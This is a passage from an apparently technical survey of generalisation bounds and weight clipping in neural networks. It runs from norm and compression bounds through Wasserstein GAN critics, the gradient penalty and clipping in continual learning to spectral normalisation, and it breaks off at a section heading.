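They also show that a spectral norm limit alone cannot give a guarantee independent of width. In the worst case, the complexity of the class includes a factor of the square root of the width, which is 100 for layers of 10,000 units. In *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, Magen and Shamir (2023) found that a Frobenius limit on the first layer and spectral limits on the others are enough for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the size of the network. However, the number of examples required can grow exponentially in the square of the norm divided by the accuracy.

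For clipped networks, the most convenient version of the result by Golowich and colleagues uses the largest total weight entering any unit of each layer. If Mᵢ now stands for that total in layer i, and the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the bound is of order

M₁ · … · M_l · √((l + ln d)/m).

This needs only the first power of each layer's total, while Bartlett's bound for three layers depends on the sixth power of A. The product of the totals is the Lipschitz ceiling from the covering proof, which is 4,000B³ for the network with 661 parameters. The table compares the two approaches for a million examples and a loss between 0 and 1. The norm bound omits constant factors and biases.

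| Weight range B | Product of the totals | Norm bound | Bound from counting parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 9.2 | 0.076 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 0.074 | 0.064 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.009 | 0.058 |

The norm bound is better than the parameter-counting bound only when the clipping range is narrow. It can also work for networks with more parameters than examples. For the MNIST network with 322,001 parameters, it falls to about 0.1 at B = 0.005, where parameter counting gives no useful bound. At that range, though, changing a single pixel by 1 moves the output by at most 0.01, and the output can vary much only if hundreds of pixels act together through nearly all the units.

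Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, returned to counting parameters but measured weights from their starting values. Their proof, like the one for clipped networks, covers the parameters with a fine grid. Let β be the distance from the initial weights, measured as the sum of the spectral norms of the layers' changes. The Lipschitz constant in the parameters is of order e^β. Only its logarithm enters the bound, so the bound is of order √(Pβ/m) and contains no product of spectral norms.

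Long and Sedghi compare their bound with the spectral bound on networks whose layers start as the identity and then change by the same small amount in every weight. Such a network with ten layers, 16 channels, 3 × 3 filters and 32 × 32 images has 23,040 parameters. With 50,000 examples, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the leading term is about 9 for their bound and about 4 × 10^14 for the spectral bound. Both are useless as guarantees, since an error rate cannot exceed 1, but the difference shows how quickly a product of norms grows with depth.

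Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, computed a dozen such bounds on Rademacher complexity for two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 6 and 11 layers, and plotted them on a scale running to 10^40. They also trained networks under explicit limits on each layer's Lipschitz constant and its distance from the starting weights. These limits could be quite tight before performance suffered, and about equally tight for easy and hard tasks. Trained networks therefore have larger weights than they need, and part of the weakness of norm bounds comes from how people train networks rather than from the theory.

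### Bounds that grow with the data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that spectral bounds can grow with the size of the training set while the test error falls. They trained fully connected networks of width 1,024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes m, until each network classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as m^(−0.43). But the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m, so the bounds grew as m^0.68 or faster. At these rates, 16 times as much data cuts the test error to less than a third but raises the bounds more than sixfold.

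These experiments used one example per gradient step. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the increase is not universal. Even so, these bounds do not explain why more data helps, because they can get worse as the training set grows.

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the uniform guarantee itself was at fault, and constructed a simple learning problem in which it must fail. In a version with 1,000 training examples, each input has one informative coordinate, equal to 0.063 for yes and −0.063 for no, and a million coordinates of Gaussian noise. The squared length of the noise is about 32. The classifier is a single weighted sum, trained by one pass of gradient descent starting from zero weights. This gives the informative coordinate a weight of 63, and makes the noise weights equal to the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label (1 or −1).

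- On a new example, the informative coordinate contributes 4 in the right direction, and the noise contributes a random number with a standard deviation of about 1. The error rate is about 0.004%.
- On a training example, the example's own noise is part of the weights and adds about 32 in the right direction. The training error is zero.
- On a training example with its noise reversed, the noise contributes about −32 and the total is −28. The classifier gets all 1,000 of these reversed examples wrong.

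Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed data set is exactly as likely to occur as the original. A uniform guarantee may fail on a small fraction δ of all possible data sets, but if δ is at most ¼, it must hold for both some data set and its reversal. On the reversed set, the guarantee also covers the classifier trained on the original, which misclassifies every point in the reversed set but has a true error of almost zero. The guarantee must therefore allow a difference of nearly 1 between sample error and true error.

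The argument holds even if the hypothesis class contains only the classifiers that this training procedure produces, all of which have a tiny true error. It also covers bounds that give each classifier its own value, and Nagarajan and Kolter extend it to PAC-Bayes bounds, which later work on compression uses.

They found the same pattern in a network with 100,000 hidden ReLU units, trained to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell steadily with more training data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that gradient descent finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale, with tiny distortions around the training points that hardly affect predictions on new data.

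Nagarajan and Kolter's proof applies only to two-sided guarantees, which limit the difference between training and true error in both directions. A forum essay, *Re: uniform convergence bounds, you say*, therefore overstates the result when it calls the paper the "proverbial final nail in the coffin" for this kind of explanation. In the paper's example, the sample error is far above the true error, so the argument doesn't rule out a guarantee that only limits how far the true error can exceed the sample error. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that existing techniques are two-sided and that making them one-sided is hard. They also leave open whether uniform guarantees work for networks trained with explicit regularisation. The published NeurIPS reviews were divided. One referee called the title's claim original but did not think it correct, but the conference gave the paper an Outstanding New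 Directions award.

Clipping is a form of explicit regularisation, but it would make this classifier generalise worse. With B = 1, it leaves the noise weights unchanged, because their typical size is 0.18, and cuts the informative weight from 63 to 1, which reduces the useful contribution from 4 to 0.063. The classifier still has zero training error, but its error rate on new data rises from 0.004% to about 47.5%. Limiting each weight separately harms a classifier that relies on one strong signal, and it does not limit the combined effect of a million weak ones.

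### Guarantees for compressed networks

A more successful approach charges each network for the length of its own description. Before seeing the data, one fixes a code that assigns a string of bits to every network, so that no string is the beginning of another. In the union bound, a network with a description of b bits gets a share 2^(−b) of the failure probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network then satisfies

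gap ≤ √( (b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ).

If all descriptions have the same length, this is the bound for finite classes. When lengths differ, a network that training has made easy to describe gets a much better guarantee than the rest of its class. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to networks drawn at random from a probability distribution. The bound depends on how far the distribution after training departs from the prior, a distribution fixed in advance.

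Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, obtained the first guarantees below 100% error for networks of practical size by compressing trained networks with standard tools. They estimated that a bound would become sharp for a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy if it could be compressed to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size they achieved. This is consistent with the formula above, which for 30 KiB (245,760 bits) and 1.2 million images gives a gap of at most 0.27 and an error rate of at most 37%, compared with the true 30%. At ten times the size, the bound on the error rate is about 94%.

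Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks much further and argued that compressibility alone explains much of the networks' success. A network trained on structured data turns out to have a short description, but one that had memorised random labels could not, because random labels cannot be compressed.

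Compression bounds now apply to language models. *Requential Coding* (2026) trained models of several sizes for one pass over 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and computed a guarantee for each from its compressed size. The guarantees improved as the models grew, in step with the loss on new text, whereas the parameter-count bound always gets worse with size. Earlier compression bounds, which came from rounding weights to 4 bits, are competitive only for small models trained on much more data than their size warrants. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies compression bounds to language models that receive further training on tasks with checkable answers. It compresses only the change from the original model, since the original and the change together determine the final weights.

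*Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) disputes that these bounds explain generalisation. It argues that the compressed network often has a much higher training error than the original, so the bound may tell us more about the quality of the compression than about why the original generalises. It also finds that the distance from the prior hardly changes with the number of training examples, although learning becomes easier with more data. Nagarajan and Kolter's example supports part of this criticism. Deleting the million noise weights gives a classifier with a short description and a good guarantee, but they prove that no uniform argument can extend that guarantee to the original classifier.

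Compression bounds are therefore informative about the compressed network, and that is enough for anyone willing to use it in place of the original.

### Low rank and bounded weights

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm bounds for uncompressed networks as generally vacuous and notes that some are larger for networks that generalise better. Recent work has tried to find which properties of trained weights a better bound should use.

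Rank is one possible measure of the weights. A 250 × 250 matrix of rank 10 is the product of a 250 × 10 and a 10 × 250 matrix, so about 5,000 numbers describe it instead of 62,500. In many experiments, gradient descent on deep networks produces weight matrices that are close to low rank, especially with weight decay. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) proves a guarantee in which the number of examples needed for width w, rank r and l layers grows as w·r·l² instead of w²·l², apart from logarithmic factors. For four layers of width 250 and rank 10, w·r·l² is 40,000 and w²·l² is 1,000,000.

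Real weight matrices have only approximately low rank, so Ledent and colleagues split each matrix into the directions in which it stretches vectors strongly and the rest. They cover the strong part, which has low rank, by counting parameters, and the weak part, which is small, by a norm bound. The split point can vary between layers and be chosen after training. Without further optimisation, the bounds are still vacuous for large networks. They also require the weights themselves to have low rank, while most of the evidence for low rank concerns the signals passing between layers.

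*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) measures the weights along each path from input to output in a shallow network, relative to their initial values. On MNIST, this quantity is much smaller than when measured relative to zero, and it barely changes as the network widens.

Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, design the training so that a covering argument applies. Their networks use the logistic sigmoid and have many more parameters than there are examples. Before training, they randomly remove connections until each unit after the first hidden layer has only r inputs. They draw the weights between hidden layers uniformly from [−B, B], use a wider range for the first layer, and start all output weights at zero.

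Gradient descent then uses step sizes that add up to at most 2, and tries to choose each step so that the training error falls by at least half the step size times the squared length of the gradient. These two rules keep the weights bounded without clipping. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the whole vector of weights moves by at most √(2 × 2 × initial training error). The output weights start at zero, so the initial error is the average of y², which is at most 1 if y lies between −1 and 1. In that case the weights move a total distance of at most 2, so none ends up more than 2 outside its initial range.

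The random pruning also matters, because in a fully connected network the total weight entering a unit can grow with the width even if every weight is bounded. Here each hidden unit after the first layer has r inputs, so the total weight entering it, excluding the bias, is at most rB + 2√r, however wide the network is.

Kohler and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of these networks falls as m^(−2p/(2p+d)), apart from a logarithmic factor, if the target is roughly p times differentiable and has d inputs. No method can achieve a faster rate over all such targets. With p = 2 and ten inputs, halving the error takes about 11 times as many examples, but the networks need far fewer if the data lie near a surface of low dimension. The theorem analyses the gradient descent steps themselves, so unlike Barron's result it does not assume that training finds the network with the lowest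 training error. It applies only to this pruning, this starting point and these step sizes. The theorem gives a rate of convergence, not a numerical bound for a particular trained network, and the experiments used simulated data with a single input.

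## 2017: Weight clipping as a training step in Wasserstein GANs

Kohler and colleagues keep the weights bounded by choosing the step sizes carefully. Clipping imposes the bound directly, and it became widely known as a training step in 2017, for a purpose other than generalisation. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) needed a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant to measure how far apart two distributions are, so they clipped its weights.

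### Why the critic must be Lipschitz

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce new examples, such as photographs of bedrooms, that resemble those in a collection. It consists of two networks that train in turn. The discriminator learns to estimate the probability that a picture came from the collection, and the generator learns to turn random numbers into pictures that fool the discriminator. If the discriminator were perfect at every stage, the generator would be minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

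The Jensen–Shannon divergence can be flat, which leaves the generator with no gradient to follow. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of real data spread evenly along a vertical line and generated data spread along a parallel line at distance θ. The divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, for every θ except zero, where it is 0. Moving the generated line closer to the real one therefore does not reduce the divergence until the two lines coincide.

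The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, is the least average distance over which one has to move the mass of one distribution to turn it into the other. For the two lines it is θ, so it falls steadily as they approach each other. Finding the cheapest way to move the mass is intractable for pictures, but a theorem by Kantorovich and Rubinstein gives the same number in another form:

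The Wasserstein distance W between the real and generated data is the maximum difference between the average of f on real data and the average of f on generated data, taken in that order, over all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

The function f is the critic, which replaces the discriminator. It gives each example a score instead of a probability, and training raises the scores of real data and lowers those of generated data.

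Without a Lipschitz limit the maximum would be infinite, because multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies the difference by ten. In the example, each real point has a generated point beside it at distance θ. With a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the scores of the two points differ by at most θ, and so do the averages. A critic that scores each point by minus its horizontal coordinate gives a difference of exactly θ. If the limit is K instead of 1, the maximum is K times the Wasserstein distance.

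Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, when the critic is optimal, the slope of its scores at the generated examples gives the slope of the Wasserstein distance. The generator can therefore improve by moving its examples in the direction that raises their scores.

### Clipping after every critic step

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw 64 real examples and 64 generated ones, and change the critic's weights by a small step that increases the difference between the average scores.
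2. Reset every critic weight outside [−0.01, 0.01] to the nearest endpoint.
3. Repeat both steps until the critic has had five updates.
4. Draw 64 new generated examples and change the generator's weights by a small step that raises their average score.

Clipping applies only to the critic's weights. It keeps them in a compact (closed and bounded) set, so one constant K limits the slope of every critic in the class. K depends on the weight range and the architecture, but not on the weights that training finds.

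The algorithm never uses the value of K. A different K would rescale the critic's scores and the generator's gradient by a constant factor. The optimiser, RMSProp, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so this factor hardly affects the steps. The factor does affect the reported distance, which is why Arjovsky and colleagues warn against comparing the losses of models with different critics.

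When the method was trained on photographs of bedrooms, the critic's estimate of the Wasserstein distance fell as the generated pictures improved, while the corresponding estimate in ordinary GANs often stayed constant or rose. The method also produced usable pictures with a generator that lacked batch normalisation (a rescaling of each unit's signals across a batch of examples), whereas an ordinary GAN failed to learn with the same generator. Training sometimes became unstable with high learning rates or with optimisers that use momentum, such as Adam.

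Arjovsky and colleagues nevertheless called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce a Lipschitz constraint. A wide clipping range makes it harder to train the critic to its optimum, because the weights take a long time to reach the limits. RMSProp typically moves a weight by about the learning rate, here 0.00005, in each step, so a weight starting at zero needs about 200 steps to reach 0.01 but 20,000 to reach 1. A narrow range can make gradients vanish in critics with many layers or without batch normalisation. They also tried projecting the weights onto a sphere, which made little difference. They kept clipping because it was simple and already worked well, and encouraged other researchers to find something better.

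### How large the constant is

If distance is measured as the largest change in any input, K for a fully connected critic is the product of each layer's largest possible row sum. With 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and weight range B, K is 4,000B³. Arjovsky and colleagues also tried a fully connected critic with four hidden layers of 512 units on 64 × 64 pixel colour pictures, which have 12,288 inputs. The table gives K for both critics.

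| Weight range B | K with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units | K with 12,288 inputs, four hidden layers of 512 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000004 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 84,000 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 8.4 billion |
| 1 | 4,000 | 8.4 × 10^14 |

At the recommended range of 0.01, the small critic is almost flat, while the cap on the large one is so high that it hardly restricts it.

The clipped networks are also only a small part of the functions with Lipschitz constant K, so clipping does more than scale the Wasserstein distance by an unknown K. The Wasserstein distance normally uses Euclidean distance between examples. If all the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the generated data are the real data shifted by a Euclidean distance of 0.3, the Wasserstein distance is 0.3 whatever the direction of the shift. For the small critic with B = 0.01, changing one input by t moves the score by at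 most 20 × 20 × 0.01³ × t = 0.0004t. If the shift changes only one input, the best clipped critic gives 0.00012. If it changes all ten inputs equally, each by 0.095, the best clipped critic gives 0.00038, about three times as much. For a fully connected critic on 12,288 inputs, the ratio can reach 111. Slightly brightening a whole picture can therefore affect the result far more than a change of the same Euclidean length in a single pixel.

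An appendix to *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov, 2017) proves that few clipped networks reach the largest Lipschitz constant that clipping allows. To reach it, a ReLU critic must have every weight at an end of its range, and each input's weights into the first hidden layer must all have the same sign. Such a critic depends only on the sum of its inputs, with some of their signs reversed. An optimal critic with Lipschitz limit K must reach slope K somewhere, so it is almost never among the clipped networks.

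### What clipping does to the critic

Within months, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) showed the practical effects of weight clipping in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*. They first trained critics to their optimum on simple two-dimensional data sets, which Petzka and colleagues identify as 8 Gaussian clusters, 25 Gaussian clusters and a "Swiss roll" spiral. In place of a generator, they used the real data with Gaussian noise added. The noise leaves the average position unchanged, so a critic can distinguish the two distributions only by finer features, such as the spread and the gaps between clusters.

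The clipped critics missed these features and learned very simple functions. An optimal critic has slope 1 almost everywhere on the data, rising and falling from one cluster to the next. Training pushes a clipped network to be as steep as possible, which requires its units to be alike and so limits the detail it can represent. Gulrajani and colleagues call this "capacity underuse".

Training also drove the weights of a clipped critic towards the two ends of the allowed range. A steeper critic separates the averages further, so weights tend to grow until clipping stops them. A weight limited to these two values carries one bit of information, whereas a grid fine enough to cover the class needed about 24 bits per weight at B = 1.

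The third problem was the size of the gradients inside deep critics. Gulrajani and colleagues trained critics with 12 layers of ReLU units and no batch normalisation on the Swiss roll, using clipping ranges of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. In each case the gradient grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. A rough calculation shows why the range is hard to choose. If each layer has 512 units, half of them active, and every weight is B or −B at random, passing back through a layer multiplies the gradient by about 16B.

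- At B = 0.1 the factor is 1.6, and ten layers multiply the gradient by about 110.
- At B = 0.01 the factor is 0.16, and ten layers shrink it to about a hundred-millionth.

The gradient stays stable only when the clipping range is close to 0.0625, and the right value depends on the width and on any pattern in the signs of the weights.

Gulrajani and colleagues do not claim that each of these problems always occurs. Batch normalisation reduces them, though very deep critics often failed to converge even with it. Other limits on the weights, including weight decay and a cap on their Euclidean norm, caused similar problems.

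### The gradient penalty

Their alternative leaves the weights free and acts on the slope directly. It adds to the critic's loss a penalty

10 × (length of the critic's gradient at x̂ − 1)²,

where x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real example and a generated one. A slope of 1.5 at that point costs 2.5, and so does a slope of 0.5. The reason for choosing these lines is a property of the optimal critic. If one pairs real and generated points according to the cheapest way of moving the mass, the critic has slope exactly 1 along the line joining each pair, provided that it is differentiable there.

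The penalty performed much better than clipping. On CIFAR-10, the generated pictures improved faster and reached a higher quality, even with the same optimiser and learning rate. Gulrajani and colleagues also tried six varied architectures on bedroom photographs, including one with 101 layers in each network, and only the gradient penalty trained all six with one group of settings. In a larger test, which did not include clipping, they drew 200 architectures at random and trained each on small ImageNet pictures, once with the penalty and once as an ordinary GAN. They measured quality by the Inception score, which is high when an image classifier recognises each picture confidently and the pictures cover many categories. With a score of 5 as the threshold, 147 architectures succeeded only with the penalty, 42 with both methods, 11 with neither and none only as an ordinary GAN.

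Clipping limits the slope of every critic at every input, but the gradient penalty gives no such guarantee. It only discourages slopes that are too steep or too shallow at the points sampled during training, so the critic can be arbitrarily steep elsewhere. The penalty also leaves the weights unbounded, so the covering proof of a uniform guarantee does not apply.

Petzka and colleagues criticise the penalty for another reason. Training pairs real and generated examples at random instead of optimally, and the optimal critic's slope can be less than 1 between randomly paired points. The optimal critic can also have a kink, where its slope is undefined. For example, if the real data follow a standard Gaussian and the generated data are an equal mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians centred at −1 and 1, then −|x| is an optimal critic, with a kink in the middle of the real data. Petzka and colleagues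 therefore penalise only slopes above 1. On CIFAR-10, this version scored 7.86 against 7.82 for the original at a penalty weight of 5, and 7.82 against 7.55 at a weight of 100, so the improvement is mainly that the score depends less on the weight.

Such methods soon replaced clipping. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues, 2025) lists clipping, the gradient penalty and spectral normalisation, which rescales whole weight matrices, as the practical ways to approximate the Lipschitz constraint. It uses the Wasserstein GAN with the gradient penalty as the baseline for its method.

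### Does a small distance on the sample mean a small distance in truth?

A GAN is trained on a finite sample of real data, so its critic can overfit. Gulrajani and colleagues trained large critics on 1,000 MNIST digits and compared each critic's loss on those digits with its loss on held-out digits. The gap between the two losses grew with both weight clipping and the gradient penalty.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, showed that the Wasserstein distance between two samples need not be close to the distance between the distributions they were drawn from. Their example is a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with variance 1/d in each coordinate, so that most points lie about 1 from the centre and about 1.4 from one another. Unless the samples are exponentially large in d, hardly any point has a close neighbour,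 so two samples from the same distribution have a Wasserstein distance above 1, although the true distance is 0.

The reverse error, where a poor generator appears to match the distribution, is worse. Suppose a generator has memorised a million training examples in 1,000 dimensions and outputs nothing else. Its distance from the training data is zero. But a fresh point from the true distribution almost certainly lies more than 1.2 away from every memorised example, so the generator's distance from the true distribution is about 1.2 or more. A generator that always outputs the centre of the distribution would have a smaller distance, about 1.

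The cause is the size of the Lipschitz class. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the Wasserstein distance between two samples is the largest difference that von Luxburg and Bousquet studied, which shrinks only like n^(−1/d). The Jensen–Shannon divergence does not shrink as n grows, because two finite samples from a continuous distribution have no point in common, so their divergence is always log 2.

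A GAN does not compute either quantity, because its critic is a network of fixed size. Arora and colleagues define the neural net distance as the same maximum over only those functions that the critic's architecture can represent. They prove that, with high probability, it differs between the samples and the true distributions by at most ε if each sample has at least

C · P · Δ² · ln(ΛP/ε) / ε²

examples. Here C is a constant, P is the number of the critic's parameters, Δ is the largest size of its output, and Λ is its Lipschitz constant in the parameters. The proof is the covering argument for clipped networks, so Λ again appears only inside the logarithm. It needs bounded parameters and a finite Λ, and clipping provides both.

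The generator can be of any size and can depend on the training data. The guarantee for the real sample covers every critic at once and does not involve the generator, and new examples can be generated as needed. Arora and colleagues show that the guarantee therefore holds at every step of training, unless the number of steps is exponential in P.

The width of the clipping range does not affect how informative this guarantee is. For the small critic with 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, without biases, clipping the weights at 0.01 instead of 1 gives the same functions with every output multiplied by a millionth. The estimated distance and the error of the estimate shrink by the same factor. Whatever the clipping bound B, the covering argument shows that with a million examples every such critic's average score on the sample is within 5% of its output range of the true average.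 In supervised learning a narrower range helped slightly, because the labels fix the scale on which errors count, but nothing fixes the scale of a critic's scores.

The same argument gives only a weak guarantee for larger critics. The fully connected critic on 12,288 inputs has about seven million weights. By this argument, bringing the error down to 12% of the output range would take about two billion real pictures.

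The theorem also implies that a generator can score about as well as the true distribution by repeating a large enough sample of real examples, because every critic in the class gives that sample nearly the same average score as the full distribution. Arora and colleagues conclude that a critic with P parameters cannot distinguish the true distribution from one with only about P/ε² distinct outputs, up to logarithmic factors. Giving the critic more real data does not help, because the limit comes from its size. For the small critic, the score of a generator that stores a million examples differs from that of a perfect generator by at most 5% of the output range.

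### Small enough to generalise, rich enough to tell distributions apart

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) describe both sides of this conflict in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*. The class of critics should be small enough that sample averages match the true averages, but large enough that a distance of zero implies identical distributions. They call such a class discriminative. A larger class can only make the distance a stricter test and the sample error larger.

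Even the class of critics with a single unit is discriminative if the activation is continuous and not a polynomial and the weights are unrestricted. If every such unit has the same average output under two distributions, so does every weighted sum of units. By the universal approximation theorem, these sums come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on a closed, bounded region. Every continuous function on that region therefore has the same average under both distributions, which means the distributions are equal.

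For ReLU units, bounded inner weights and biases are enough for universal approximation, because a factor can move from the inner weights to the outer ones. Hornik showed in 1993 that sigmoid and tanh units also give universal approximation with arbitrarily small inner weights. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues cite Barron to say that bounded weights are not enough for these units. That claim is too strong, because Barron's gap arises when the outer weights have a fixed total, and the weighted sums in their theorem can have outer weights of any size.

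The activation affects how strict the test is. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues prove that if a function is a weighted sum of units and the absolute values of its outer weights add up to A, its averages under two distributions differ by at most A times the neural net distance between them. One example is the function x² for x between −1 and 1, with one-unit critics whose weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and a neural net distance of 0.001.

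- The softplus network that comes within 0.0005 of x² has outer weights of 400 on each of two units, plus a constant, which costs nothing. So A = 800, and the two averages of x² can differ by 0.8. Since x² lies between 0 and 1, this says almost nothing.
- The ReLU network that comes within 0.0004 of x² has 392 units with outer weights of at most 0.1. So A is at most 39.2, and the averages differ by at most 0.04.

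How similar two distributions must be when a clipped critic finds a small distance between them thus depends on the activation. In high dimension, a small distance guarantees little even for ReLU. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues translate their bound for one ReLU unit into the bounded Lipschitz distance, which is like the Wasserstein distance but also limits the size of the critic's scores. If the generator class contains the true distribution and training is perfect, the error with m examples and d inputs falls as m^(−1/(d+3)), apart from logarithmic factors. With ten inputs, halving the error takes about 8,000 times as many examples.

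They also give a guarantee for any critic whose P parameters lie between −1 and 1 and whose output is Lipschitz in the parameters with constant Λ. Its main term is 16√(2π) · PΛ/√m, so Λ multiplies the whole bound instead of appearing in a logarithm. For the network with 661 parameters, Λ = 13,241 is valid and gives a bound of about 350,000 with a million examples, although the outputs span a range of less than 9,000. Arora's theorem is therefore more useful for clipped critics, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suggest the spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky as a sharper replacement for their own.

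In their view, clipping cannot help a critic tell distributions apart, because it only removes functions from the critic's function class. Its benefits are more stable training and a guarantee of generalisation.

### Clipping in continual and reinforcement learning

*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Lan and colleagues, 2024) later used clipping to keep networks trainable when they learn for a long time from changing data. The weights of such networks keep growing, and many of the networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

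Weight clipping can also use a range that differs from layer to layer. Training starts with weights drawn uniformly from [−s, s], for example with s = 1/√n in a layer whose units have n incoming connections. After each step, clipping moves any weight or bias outside [−κs, κs] to the nearer endpoint, where κ is a number such as 2. With n = 1,000 and κ = 2, the range is ±0.063, and the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights can still sum to about 63. This maximum grows in proportion to √n, whereas with a fixed range it grows in proportion to n.

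The usual remedies for growing weights pull every weight towards zero or towards its starting value at each step, including weights that have learned something useful. Clipping leaves a weight alone as long as it stays within the range. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether this matters:

- They trained an 18-layer convolutional network on half of CIFAR-10 and then on the other half. It reached a lower test accuracy than one trained on all the data from the start. Clipping the weights once, between the two halves, removed the difference, and clipping at every step improved accuracy in both stages.
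- They fed a network with hidden layers of 300 and 150 units a stream of a million examples, one at a time, and reshuffled the labels every 2,500 examples. On two image collections, the methods designed against loss of plasticity all kept their accuracy, but only clipping kept improving.
- In simulated robot control, a standard reinforcement learning method called PPO can get worse when it trains for too long. With clipping it continued to improve. The published curves cover only the environments where this collapse occurs.
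- Two agents that learned Atari games while updating their networks ten times as often as usual performed poorly, and clipping improved them greatly.

Elsayed and colleagues tuned the settings of each method separately, which makes the comparison fairer. The paper proves that a clipped network is Lipschitz in its input and that an update can change the network's output only by a bounded amount. It does not prove a generalisation guarantee, although some of its results concern accuracy on new data. For the link to generalisation, it relies on earlier work in which smoother networks did better.

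A Lipschitz constant alone would not explain the gains. With 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 150 units and κ = 2, the Lipschitz bound lets an output change by up to about 47,500 times the largest change in any input. The usual uniform guarantees would not cover the streaming experiments either, because they assume that all examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and the task in these experiments changes every few thousand examples.

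Elsayed and colleagues suspect that clipping reduces the expressiveness of large networks only a little, since their weights usually move only slightly during training. They left the question to future work.

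## 2018–2026: Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant

Clipping limits each weight separately, so the network's Lipschitz constant still depends on its width, its depth and the signs of its weights. Since 2018, many researchers have instead set an upper bound on the constant, usually 1, and constrained every layer so that the network cannot exceed it. The network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, and ReLU has a constant of 1, so for Euclidean distance it is enough to keep the spectral norm of every weight matrix at or below 1. Multiplying the output by K changes the bound to K.

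### Dividing by the spectral norm

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, divided each weight matrix in the discriminator by an estimate of its spectral norm every time the network used it, instead of clipping the weights. They estimated the norm by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that the matrix stretches most, and the factor by which the matrix stretches it approaches the spectral norm.

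The table gives the largest Lipschitz constant, in Euclidean distance, that each method allows for the fully connected critic with 12,288 inputs and four hidden layers of 512 units.

| Constraint | Largest possible constant |
|---|---|
| Clipping at 0.1 | 76 million |
| Clipping at 0.01 | 760 |
| Clipping at 0.001 | 0.0076 |
| Spectral norm at most 1 in every layer | 1 |

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) uses, for another purpose, the inequality that gives the figures for clipping. If every entry of an m × n matrix is at most B in absolute value, the matrix's spectral norm is at most B√(mn). Multiplying these bounds across layers gives a ceiling on the product of the layers' spectral norms, which a critic reaches when all its weights equal B. If the weights are instead 0.01 and −0.01 at random, the product is only about 0.03, compared with a ceiling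 of 760.

Lowering the clipping range to 0.00265 would reduce the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant to 1, but the clipped critics would still be a poor substitute for the spectrally normalised ones, because changing a single pixel by 1 could change a clipped critic's score by at most 0.009, compared with up to 1 for a spectrally normalised critic.

The difference comes from the matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions. The largest is the spectral norm. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, which is at most 26.2 for a 512 × 512 matrix clipped at 0.01. Such a matrix can reach its maximum spectral norm of 5.12 only if all its other singular values are zero. A spectral norm limit of 1 allows all 512 singular values to equal 1.

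On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a third photograph collection, Miyato and colleagues used spectral normalisation to produce images at least as good as those from earlier stabilising methods. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019) lists weight clipping and the gradient penalty among the methods they compared. In *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020) attribute the benefit to the discriminator's gradients, which explode or vanish in deep clipped critics but not under spectral normalisation. They also report that the most popular version needs no tuning, while stricter versions perform poorly without it. The method's success in GANs is therefore weak evidence that the benefit comes from a strict Lipschitz limit.

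### The absolute-value function

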